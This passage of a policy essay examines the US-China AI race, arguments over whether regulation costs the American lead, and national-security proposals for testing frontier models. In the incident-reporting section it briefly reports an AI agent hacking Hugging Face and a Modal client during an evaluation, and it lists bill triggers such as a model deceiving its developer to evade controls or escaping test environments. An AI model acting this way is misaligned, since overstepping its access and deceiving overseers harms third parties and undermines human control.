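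Some of that evidence has weakened. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. A government hiding a crash program would probably want stricter rules. Still, China is now preparing to control some of the same kinds of technology that the United States controls.

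### Three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that even a country that could win an AI race should not want one. The United States might lose, and a race could lead to war, partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centers while superintelligence remained theoretical, but think the temptation would grow if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan and its chip factories would add to the danger.

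Their third risk is that people lose control of the AI. Developers in a race have less time for safety research and more reason to keep their findings secret. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. For example, if five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

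Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a large American lead would buy time for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that the United States would use its lead to work on safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. They would rather share safety research with China. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

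### How the story could come true

If the United States wrongly believes that China is racing, it could give China a reason to start. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the pursuit of superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because even the winner of a race could face war, loss of control or the erosion of liberal democracy. Each side in a trust dilemma would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

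Some made-up numbers show how this works. Each one is the value of an outcome to the United States:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability American officials assign to China holding back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than one half. If a story about Chinese ambitions lowers the officials' estimate from 60% to 40%, racing becomes the better choice even though nothing in China has changed. Chinese officials can make the same calculation about the United States, and an American decision to race would confirm their fears.

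The conclusion depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the United States would do better to race no matter what China did. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be to the country that built it.

Some evidence suggests that American policy affects Chinese choices in this way. Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Chan sees a similar effect in how American export controls sped up China's push to make its own chips.

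Essays from a Cambridge University project, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, warn that the arms-race framing can become self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate. It is hard to tell when this has happened. If Beijing starts a large AGI program, its leaders might be responding to American rhetoric or to what the latest models can do. The program would be stronger evidence of a self-fulfilling race if it followed new American restrictions or a US government AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project than if it followed a major technical advance.

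### Why China's intentions may not be reassuring

Public plans can be a poor guide to what a secretive government intends. Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, and in 1955 he and his colleagues secretly decided to build one. The Chinese government could also change course quickly, since China's leading AI companies already want to build AGI. Graylin stresses how fiercely these companies compete with one another, but accepts that the state can direct them when it sees critical national interests at stake.

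American officials have also overestimated a rival. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications and major policy documents, describes how inflated estimates of Soviet strength led Washington to make policy around a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that did not exist. Uncertainty about China is a good reason to watch for signs of a crash program, such as pooled computing power or a sudden end to publication by leading researchers, but a weaker reason to assume that one is under way.

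China could gain a military advantage without such a program. He and Heeks describe the Chinese military's shift toward "intelligentized warfare," which relies on AI for combat. They cite Chinese military experts who call these capabilities a focal point of competition between major powers. A general-purpose model that a company trains for ordinary customers may also turn out to be good at hacking, as Mythos did, and the Chinese government could use such a model whatever the company intended.

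The speed of military adoption may matter as much as which country has the better models. Graylin writes that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old Claude model for operations against Iran. He says Chinese agencies face much shorter delays. If he is right, a Chinese model eight months behind the frontier could be in military use before a better American one was approved.

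## Does regulation at home hand the lead to China?

If Chinese models trail American ones by only six to nine months, a rule that held American developers back by half a year could cost the United States most or all of its lead. Opponents of AI regulation have often argued along these lines since 2025. In its strongest form, the argument goes:

1. AI will shape military and economic power, so Americans are safer if their country stays ahead of China.
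2. The American lead is real but only months long.
3. Rules for frontier models take time, money and staff away from development, and they bind American developers more than Chinese ones.
4. China will not slow down because the United States does.
5. The security that Americans would lose with part of the lead is worth more than the security they would gain from the rules.
6. Therefore, the United States should not impose these rules, at least while its lead is small.

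Someone can accept this argument and still believe that frontier models are dangerous. The argument only requires that falling behind China be worse, so its strength depends on how much delay a particular rule would cause and how much protection it would provide.

### The case against regulation

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025) that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." His opening statement at the May 2025 hearing, printed in *Winning the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), relied mainly on the history of the internet. Congress deregulated telecommunications in 1996 and passed a temporary moratorium on internet taxes in 1998, and by 2000 the country had seen five years of rapid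 growth in productivity and investment. Cruz said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, but the American one is now more than 50% larger.

This comparison is weak evidence about AI rules. Cruz himself attributed nearly all of the difference to technology and shale oil and gas, and Europe's digital rules can't explain the shale boom. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* summarizes the work of the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who thinks Europe's technology companies suffer much more from fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets than from digital regulation.

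Cruz also asked the four witnesses, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave, what European-style regulation would do. He said afterwards, in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, that they all agreed it would be disastrous. The witnesses know the industry well, but their own companies would have to follow such rules. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) pointed out that one of them, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to regulate AI two years earlier.

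The Trump administration had already adopted the argument. In January 2025 Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an executive order intended to "solidify our position as the global leader in AI." In Paris the next month, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (The Hill, *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*). In June 2026 David Sacks said that the country could lose its lead of six to nine months through overregulation (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026).

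Biden's executive order on AI did not paralyze the American industry, though some of the rhetoric implies that it did. A December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry." Biden's order was in force throughout 2024, when private investment in American AI reached $109 billion, almost 12 times the Chinese figure. Investment might have been higher still without the order.

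### What the companies asked for

The White House science office asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan in February 2025, and the largest developers answered in March. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing." It argued that China would benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" because American states can enforce their laws against American companies more easily than against Chinese ones. It therefore proposed that companies could volunteer to work with the federal government on testing and share what they learned, in return for relief from state laws, including rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states so far that year, although many state bills never become law.

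Google (2025) called the American lead "not assured" and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks." It too wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models. But it named a possible energy shortage as the main near-term constraint on AI infrastructure.

Anthropic (2025) agreed with both companies about the goal, which it described as maintaining American "dominance," and about energy. It wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and faster permits to build it. It disagreed with them about which rules would help:

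| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier models | Override them | Override them | No request to override them |
| Federal testing | Voluntary, in exchange for relief from state laws | Standards developed with industry and allied countries | Expand the government's ability to test; require testing if evidence shows critical security risks |
| Chip exports | Keep the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers but put more countries in the top one | Avoid burdens on American cloud companies | Tighten controls, including on the H20 |

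Anthropic thought some rules would protect the US lead. If China stole a single frontier model, it would get the benefit of computing power that export controls had denied it. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic wrote that strict export controls and transparency standards for developers were still "crucial next steps for securing American AI leadership."

Other critics of regulation have made similar exceptions. In 2024 an opinion article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued that the government should concentrate on "understanding AI, not regulating it." But it also called for strict cybersecurity standards at leading AI companies, which would also take time and money to meet. Its author evidently thought stopping Chinese theft was worth the time and money, so the disagreement is partly about which dangers justify a delay.

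### The Regulation Sacrifice

The most detailed reply to the argument is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at the Peking University School of Transnational Law. Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice," and summarizes it as "win first, tidy up later." He accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it, while others have questioned whether there is a race at all. He thinks deregulation serves national security only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers significantly, and getting ahead adds more to security than oversight does.

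A simple inequality shows how these assumptions fit together. Let *d* be the number of months of lead that a rule would cost, *v* the security value of each month, and *b* the security benefit of the rule. Dropping the rule makes the country safer only if

*d* × *v* > *b*

Abiri argues that *v* is small because rivals soon catch up, *d* is small because good rules cause little delay, and *b* is large.

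### Does a lead last?

Abiri's best-known evidence is that the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The figures come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

These are percentages of a rating similar to those used for chess players. If the American model had a rating of 1,300, a 9.3% lead would be about 121 points, and voters would prefer it about 67% of the time. With a 1.7% lead, or 22 points, they would prefer it about 53% of the time. The gap shrank greatly, but the percentages themselves mean little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would nearly halve the percentage gap without changing any votes. The votes also measure which answers people like, and a model that is pleasant to talk to may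 be bad at finding flaws in software.

Abiri gives plausible reasons for the convergence. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Researchers change jobs and publish their methods, and about two thirds of the general-purpose models released in 2023 were open. China caught up despite having about a tenth of America's AI computing power.

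This evidence shows that individual capabilities spread quickly, but a country that keeps improving its models can stay ahead for years, even if its rival matches each one within months. The United States seems to have done this, since Sacks still put it six to nine months ahead of China in June 2026.

Abiri and Sacks draw opposite conclusions from a short lead. Abiri thinks a few months' advantage is too brief to justify lasting risks, while Sacks thinks a country that is only months ahead must not lose any of its lead. Who is right depends largely on whether AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because losing a month would then matter far more. Abiri accepts that giving up oversight might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits.

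### Do rules slow developers down?

Abiri disputes the belief that rules cause serious delays, which he confusingly calls the "low drag" assumption. His most relevant evidence comes from China, which has required security assessments for public generative AI services since August 2023. Regulators held back Baidu's Ernie Bot for about six months, but most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once companies knew what paperwork to submit. By March 2025, China had registered 346 services.

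American opponents of regulation who describe Chinese developers as unregulated are therefore wrong. Chinese companies also did much of their catching up on Chatbot Arena after these rules took effect. But the Baidu case supports the opponents in one respect, because a six-month delay to all American development would erase between two thirds and all of a six-to-nine-month lead. China's government may have shared this concern, since it dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules before adopting them.

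Much of Abiri's other evidence comes from different industries:

- California required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, and Abiri credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and its Chinese competitor BYD.
- British regulators let financial start-ups test products under supervision in a "sandbox." Firms in the program raised 15% more money and got approval in 40% less time than usual.
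- The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let them charge companies fees and set deadlines.

The car example probably doesn't carry over to frontier AI. California's rule created customers for electric cars, and foreign carmakers had to meet it to sell in the state. A rule requiring developers to test a model for bioweapon risks creates no comparable market, and a Chinese developer can ignore it when releasing a model that anyone can download. A 2017 review that Abiri also cites reached the more modest conclusion that environmental rules usually have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

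The sandbox is a closer comparison, but opponents of regulation also support it. Cruz announced at his hearing that he would introduce a bill to create one for AI, and OpenAI asked for one in its submission. The drug example shows that a well-funded agency can work much faster, though 9.9 months is still longer than Sacks's estimate of the American lead in AI.

Abiri acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive. He cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. His evidence supports the claim that some regulation causes little delay, but Congress cannot use it to estimate how much delay a particular AI rule would cause.

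### Does getting ahead make the country safer?

Abiri thinks racing without safeguards would make the United States less safe even if it worked. In the near term, he expects cheap fake images and voices to help foreign propagandists and criminals. He argues that the main defenses, such as labels showing where an image came from and liability for platforms, need legal backing. He also cites the risk that models could help non-experts make biological weapons. In the longer term, he worries that competition over AGI could leave people unable to control it.

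If leads are as short as he believes, and Chinese developers can match an American model within months and then release their version openly, an American safety rule delays the spread of a dangerous capability by only those months. Anthropic reported in its 2025 submission that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious. Anyone could download R1, and an American testing requirement would not have stopped its release.

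A rule that stops American companies from releasing a model immediately could still give defenders valuable months before attackers have the same capability. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws, and governments could tighten controls on the sale of dangerous DNA sequences. The benefit of the rule depends on what defenders do with the time.

### What a 30-day review would cost

The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before release, if the developer agrees. A 30-day review that stopped all of the developer's work would use up about 17% of a six-month lead, or about 11% of a nine-month lead.

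Developers have other things to do before a release, however. They run their own safety tests, fix problems and prepare data centers to serve customers. A review that happens at the same time delays the release only if it takes longer than this work:

| Situation | Days lost | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review stops all work | 30 | 17% | 11% |
| 30-day review, with 20 days of other release work | 10 | 6% | 4% |
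| 30-day review, with at least 30 days of other release work | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 90-day review stops all work | 90 | 50% | 33% |

The result depends mostly on how much work the review stops. Raising the estimated lead from six months to nine reduces the loss only from 17% to 11%. Running the review alongside other work can reduce the loss to almost nothing, though officials would still take up some of the developer's staff time.

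Review delays add up only if developers have to stop work during each review. A developer that stopped everything for 30 days for each of three new models a year would lose 90 days annually, enough to use up a six-month lead in two years. If it kept working on the next model during each review, every release might come 30 days later, but the delay would not grow from year to year.

A review before release gives developers no reason to stop training. They can also use the finished model themselves, including to write code and run experiments for its successor. If a lead is valuable because AI can speed up AI research, this internal use matters more than when customers get access. A later release might also slow Chinese developers who train their models on the outputs of American ones, because they too would have to wait for access.

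A developer that waits to release a model loses revenue and feedback, and its customers have to use older models. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the longest tasks a model from 30 days earlier can complete are about 16% shorter. A month can also matter far more to a company than to the country, because the company's closest American competitor may be only weeks behind. In a voluntary program, a developer that takes part risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A rule that applied equally to all American frontier developers would reduce this problem, although it would not bind Chinese ones.

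Sacks's strongest objection is that a short review could become a long one. An understaffed agency could miss its deadline, and officials who gained the power to refuse permission could hold up a model indefinitely. That is a good reason to limit a reviewer's time and powers in law, but a much weaker reason to reject a voluntary review that already has a 30-day limit.

### The missing measurements

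Data on what frontier rules cost developers would settle much of this dispute, but neither side's main texts provide any. OpenAI and Google don't estimate the cost when they argue for overriding state laws, and neither does Abiri when he argues that it is small. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) told the White House that differing state laws disproportionately harm small businesses. That may be true of laws on how businesses use AI, but few small businesses train frontier models.

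Forecasts of what regulation will cost are a poor substitute for evidence of its effects. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank opposed to heavy regulation of technology, predicted that the European Union's AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the underlying cost study objected that the think tank had applied a worst-case figure for high-risk systems far too widely. Both the forecast and the objection concerned an early draft of the act, written before ChatGPT existed.

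For the largest developers, the money spent on compliance is probably a smaller problem than the time it takes. A company that employed 200 compliance staff at $500,000 each would spend $100 million a year, about 0.125% of the $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. The same expense could ruin a start-up, which is one reason to limit expensive requirements to the developers of the most capable models.

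Delays are harder to interpret, because a rule can postpone a product without slowing the technology behind it. The City Journal article warned in 2024 that European rules might keep Apple's new AI features out of Europe. Apple did hold them back from European iPhones for about five months after their American release, but it could continue developing them in the meantime. To measure how a frontier rule affects the American lead, researchers would need to know how many days it delayed each release and whether work on the next model slowed during that time.

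## Can national security be a reason to regulate frontier AI?

Even a rule that barely delays American developers is worth having only if it makes the country safer. Supporters of federal rules say their rules would do so, because the most capable models have themselves become a security problem. They point to three dangers, which call for different rules: models that help attackers, models that foreign governments could steal, and failures in AI systems that the government relies on.

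### Dangers and the rules they support

The main argument for testing AI models before release is that they could help attackers. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used its Claude models for hacking, fraud and surveillance and to support weapons development. According to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), the company also described five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. That description leaves open how much the models helped. Testers can study this by giving some people a model and others only a search engine, then comparing how far each group gets with a harmless version of a dangerous task. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, testers have to do this before release, because nobody can recall the weights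 once thousands of people have downloaded them.

Some of this testing requires the government's involvement. A tester can't judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct without knowing the right answer, which is classified. A company without security-cleared staff therefore can't reliably tell a dangerous answer from one that is plausible but wrong.

Regulators can also intervene where synthetic DNA is sold. A model can supply a plan for making a virus, but an attacker still needs physical material and may order synthetic DNA to get it. Under a screening rule, the seller compares each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. Screening works whatever model the attacker used, including a Chinese one that no American agency tested, but it fails if the attacker finds a seller that doesn't screen.

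Proposed security standards for AI companies are meant to prevent the theft of their models. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated foreign government from stealing its best models. A thief could then easily retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards, so testing those safeguards before release does little good if a foreign government can steal a copy.

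The usual proposal for dealing with failures is mandatory incident reporting. Without it, the developer decides whom to tell, even though government agencies, banks and utilities buy the same few models and a fault that one customer discovers may affect many others. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an evaluation. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test, and that the agent also broke into a client of another company, Modal.

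### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden's October 2023 executive order made developers tell the government about some of these dangers. The text, as given by the Federal Register, required any company developing a model above a compute threshold to report:

- its training plans and how it protected the training process from attack
- who held the model's weights and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, such as helping with biological weapons, finding software flaws or copying itself

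The main threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mostly on biological sequences it was only 10²³. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At realistic speeds, a cluster that size could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

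The rule was aimed at future models. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the strongest models, had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the main threshold. The order required only disclosure. It set no score that a model had to reach and gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a release.

Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industries that matter to national defense. Critics at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, objected to using a Cold War law in an order driven by broader worries, including discrimination and job losses. That objection is weak against the reporting section itself, which covered weapons, hacking and theft, but it is a better argument for going to Congress. Because the requirement rested on a president's reading of an old statute, the next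 president could end it without Congress. Commerce had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Trump's White House later justified the decision in its AI Action Plan, saying that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime."

Biden's order had also started a DNA screening program. The White House science office wrote standards for DNA sellers, and agencies were to require researchers with federal grants to buy only from sellers that followed them. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace these standards, so in principle the screening policy survived the order's revocation.

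### A security job for the AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute after Biden's 2023 executive order. In an October 2024 memorandum, Biden gave the institute a formal national-security role and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. Its staff were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. By the end of 2024, the institute had published tests of one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

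Biden divided the classified work among other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to build tests of models' hacking ability. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, was to test a frontier model's nuclear knowledge within 30 days of receiving the model. The institute remained the main contact for companies, so a developer would hear about problems from one civilian office. A senior official called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

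Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that such work would help the United States compete. He told officers at the National Defense University that "uncertainty breeds caution," and that soldiers and intelligence analysts would adopt AI faster if they trusted it. He compared this with the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster. The comparison works well for reliability tests, which help an agency decide whether to use a model, but less well for tests of whether a model could help a terrorist. Those tests protect the public but may not make the model more useful to a law-abiding customer.

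### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety." He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." Yet national security became an even larger part of the unit's work. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for back doors. CAISI would also represent American interests abroad against foreign rules he considered burdensome.

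The voluntary testing agreements survived, as did CAISI's role as the industry's main contact, but some of the institute's social concerns were dropped. In a 2024 memorandum, Biden had asked it for guidance on the use of models to harass or impersonate people, and Lutnick's list of tasks included nothing similar. This is some evidence that a security purpose protects a program when the administration changes. But Trump had revoked the reporting rule, which also had a security purpose. CAISI's tests may have survived mainly because companies could refuse them.

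### The June 2026 memorandum

Biden's 2024 memorandum stayed in force for more than 16 months after Trump returned to office. Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026, three days after signing the order on voluntary reviews. The new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), deals with AI that the military and intelligence agencies use, and mentions neither Commerce nor CAISI.

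| | October 2024 memorandum | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for danger to the public | AI Safety Institute, before release, if the company agrees | No instruction in the public text |
| Testing models for government use | Each agency | Each agency, with common methods from the Pentagon, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence |
| Protection from theft | Threat information and counterintelligence help for companies | Voluntary partnerships, including joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff |
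| Contract terms | Recommendations on safety and competition in buying AI | No company may be able to disable an AI system that the military depends on |

Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the 2026 policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Trump wrote these terms after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models.

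In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks that Biden relied on a civilian standards body and voluntary tests, while Trump has brought testing inside the security agencies and made reliability a contract term. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy itself, but doubts that the administration will respect the limits it has written down.

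Nguyen's description can mislead, because the two presidents were mostly testing for different things. A model can be reliable enough for military use and still help someone make a weapon. Biden's memorandum covered both reliability and misuse but assigned them to different agencies. Trump's public text covers only reliability. The June 2 order partly fills the gap with voluntary reviews. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine expect CAISI to play "a meaningful role" in them because so much of the government's expertise is there (*Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). But no memorandum now guarantees CAISI that role.

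Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two June directives together as a shift toward more caution. That reading fits the June 2 order better than the memorandum, in which Trump tells agencies to adopt the best commercial models "without delay." The memorandum defines "AI incident response," but the public text never uses the term again. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may use it.

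### What the bills would make mandatory

A president can ask companies to cooperate or refuse to buy from them, but a general duty to submit models for testing probably needs a new law. Senators had recognized this before Trump returned. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill on extreme AI risks. Its findings, published by the U.S. Congress, cite testimony that the government "may lack authorities" to deal with such risks. Since then, members of both parties have proposed at least six measures that rest largely on security:

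| Proposal | Sponsors | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year |
| Secure AI Development Act, July 2026 | Mark Warner (D) | Incident reporting would be voluntary; the government would set up a testing framework |
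| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte (R) | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, and report incidents |
| American AI Security Act, September 2026 | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Give the NSA full access to powerful models before release |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the strictest of the six on testing. It would require every developer above a compute threshold to take part in a testing program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program, and a company that refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. But a developer would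 comply by taking part and handing over what the department asks for, and the bill sets no score that a model must reach. Its immediate effect would be to give officials information, which they could use to ask Congress for stronger powers.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. A fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. DeepSeek's V3, the base of its R1 model, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold. Yet Anthropic found R1 willing to answer most questions about making biological weapons. An American model built the same way would have been exempt from the testing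 requirement.

The American AI Security Act would have the NSA check whether frontier AI models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. As Mills describes the bill, developers would have to give the NSA access, but the agency could not block a release. Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing, and Mills sees the bill as on a "collision course" with the administration's voluntary approach.

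The choice of agency matters. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian office, but it also collects hacking tools for its own use. The Energy Department can run classified nuclear tests. CAISI has the closest relationship with the companies. The Great American AI Act would build on CAISI by having it oversee private auditors, who would regularly check whether companies were doing enough about risk, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Using private auditors would save the government from hiring hundreds of specialists, but the auditors may be lenient with the companies they audit. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report each year on whether the auditors remain independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

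The same analysis lists events that would trigger a report under the FRONTIER Act even if nobody was hurt: unauthorized access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control over a model. Loss of control could well cover the July incident at OpenAI. A low reporting threshold gives the government early warnings but could also produce many reports about minor escapes from test environments.

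Proposals to prevent the theft of model weights demand less of companies. In June 2025, Gottheimer and three other House members introduced a bill that would require the NSA to write a security "playbook" for AI developers (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). The Great American AI Act would have the Government Accountability Office audit how companies protect their weights, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Advice and a one-off audit could help, but neither sets a minimum standard that companies have to meet. The lack of a standard is surprising because opponents of other AI regulation find rules against Chinese theft the easiest to accept.

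The September 2026 Senate draft was stronger than any of these bills because it included a power to block unsafe models. Senate Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it. Stan reports that companies would also have a duty to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. The senators hadn't agreed on who would run the tests.

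Those talks had stalled by the end of the month, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the deadlock partly to Trump's opposition. On November 19, after the election, three House members from both parties released an outline for a broad AI safety law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

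### Do security arguments win votes?

Security arguments have brought together people who otherwise disagree about AI regulation. Mahmood's AFPI paper rejects "safetyism" and "doomerism" and calls for less regulation of AI infrastructure. But Mahmood wants federal agencies to test frontier models independently, because open-weight models take only about three months on average to catch up with the best closed ones. After that, anyone can have the same capabilities, so the government must learn about them early. The paper doesn't propose a power to block releases, and it combines testing with stricter chip controls and a plan to "potentially disable" dangerous foreign projects.

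Safety groups want to make many of the same tests more binding. In May 2026 the advocacy group ARI proposed that developers be required to pass federal security reviews to remain eligible for government contracts, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. A company could have avoided the reviews by giving up federal business. By September, ARI and its allies were asking the Senate to require independent audits of all advanced models, after what they called a summer "wave" of incidents. Those who signed the request included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

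Five of the six proposals in the table have sponsors from both parties or come from a Republican. By contrast, almost no Republicans have supported the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill on automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit that Democrats have introduced repeatedly since 2019. Republican support is an advantage for security as a basis for regulation, but none of the six proposals had reached a floor vote by late September 2026.

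Child safety and personal dignity have a better record of winning support from both parties. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The House passed it 409 to 2. Its Senate sponsors were Cruz and Klobuchar, who couldn't agree on a frontier bill the next year. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Take It Down Act required much less of AI developers than mandatory testing would. Still, it shows that arguments other than security can unite the parties.

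### Positive linkage

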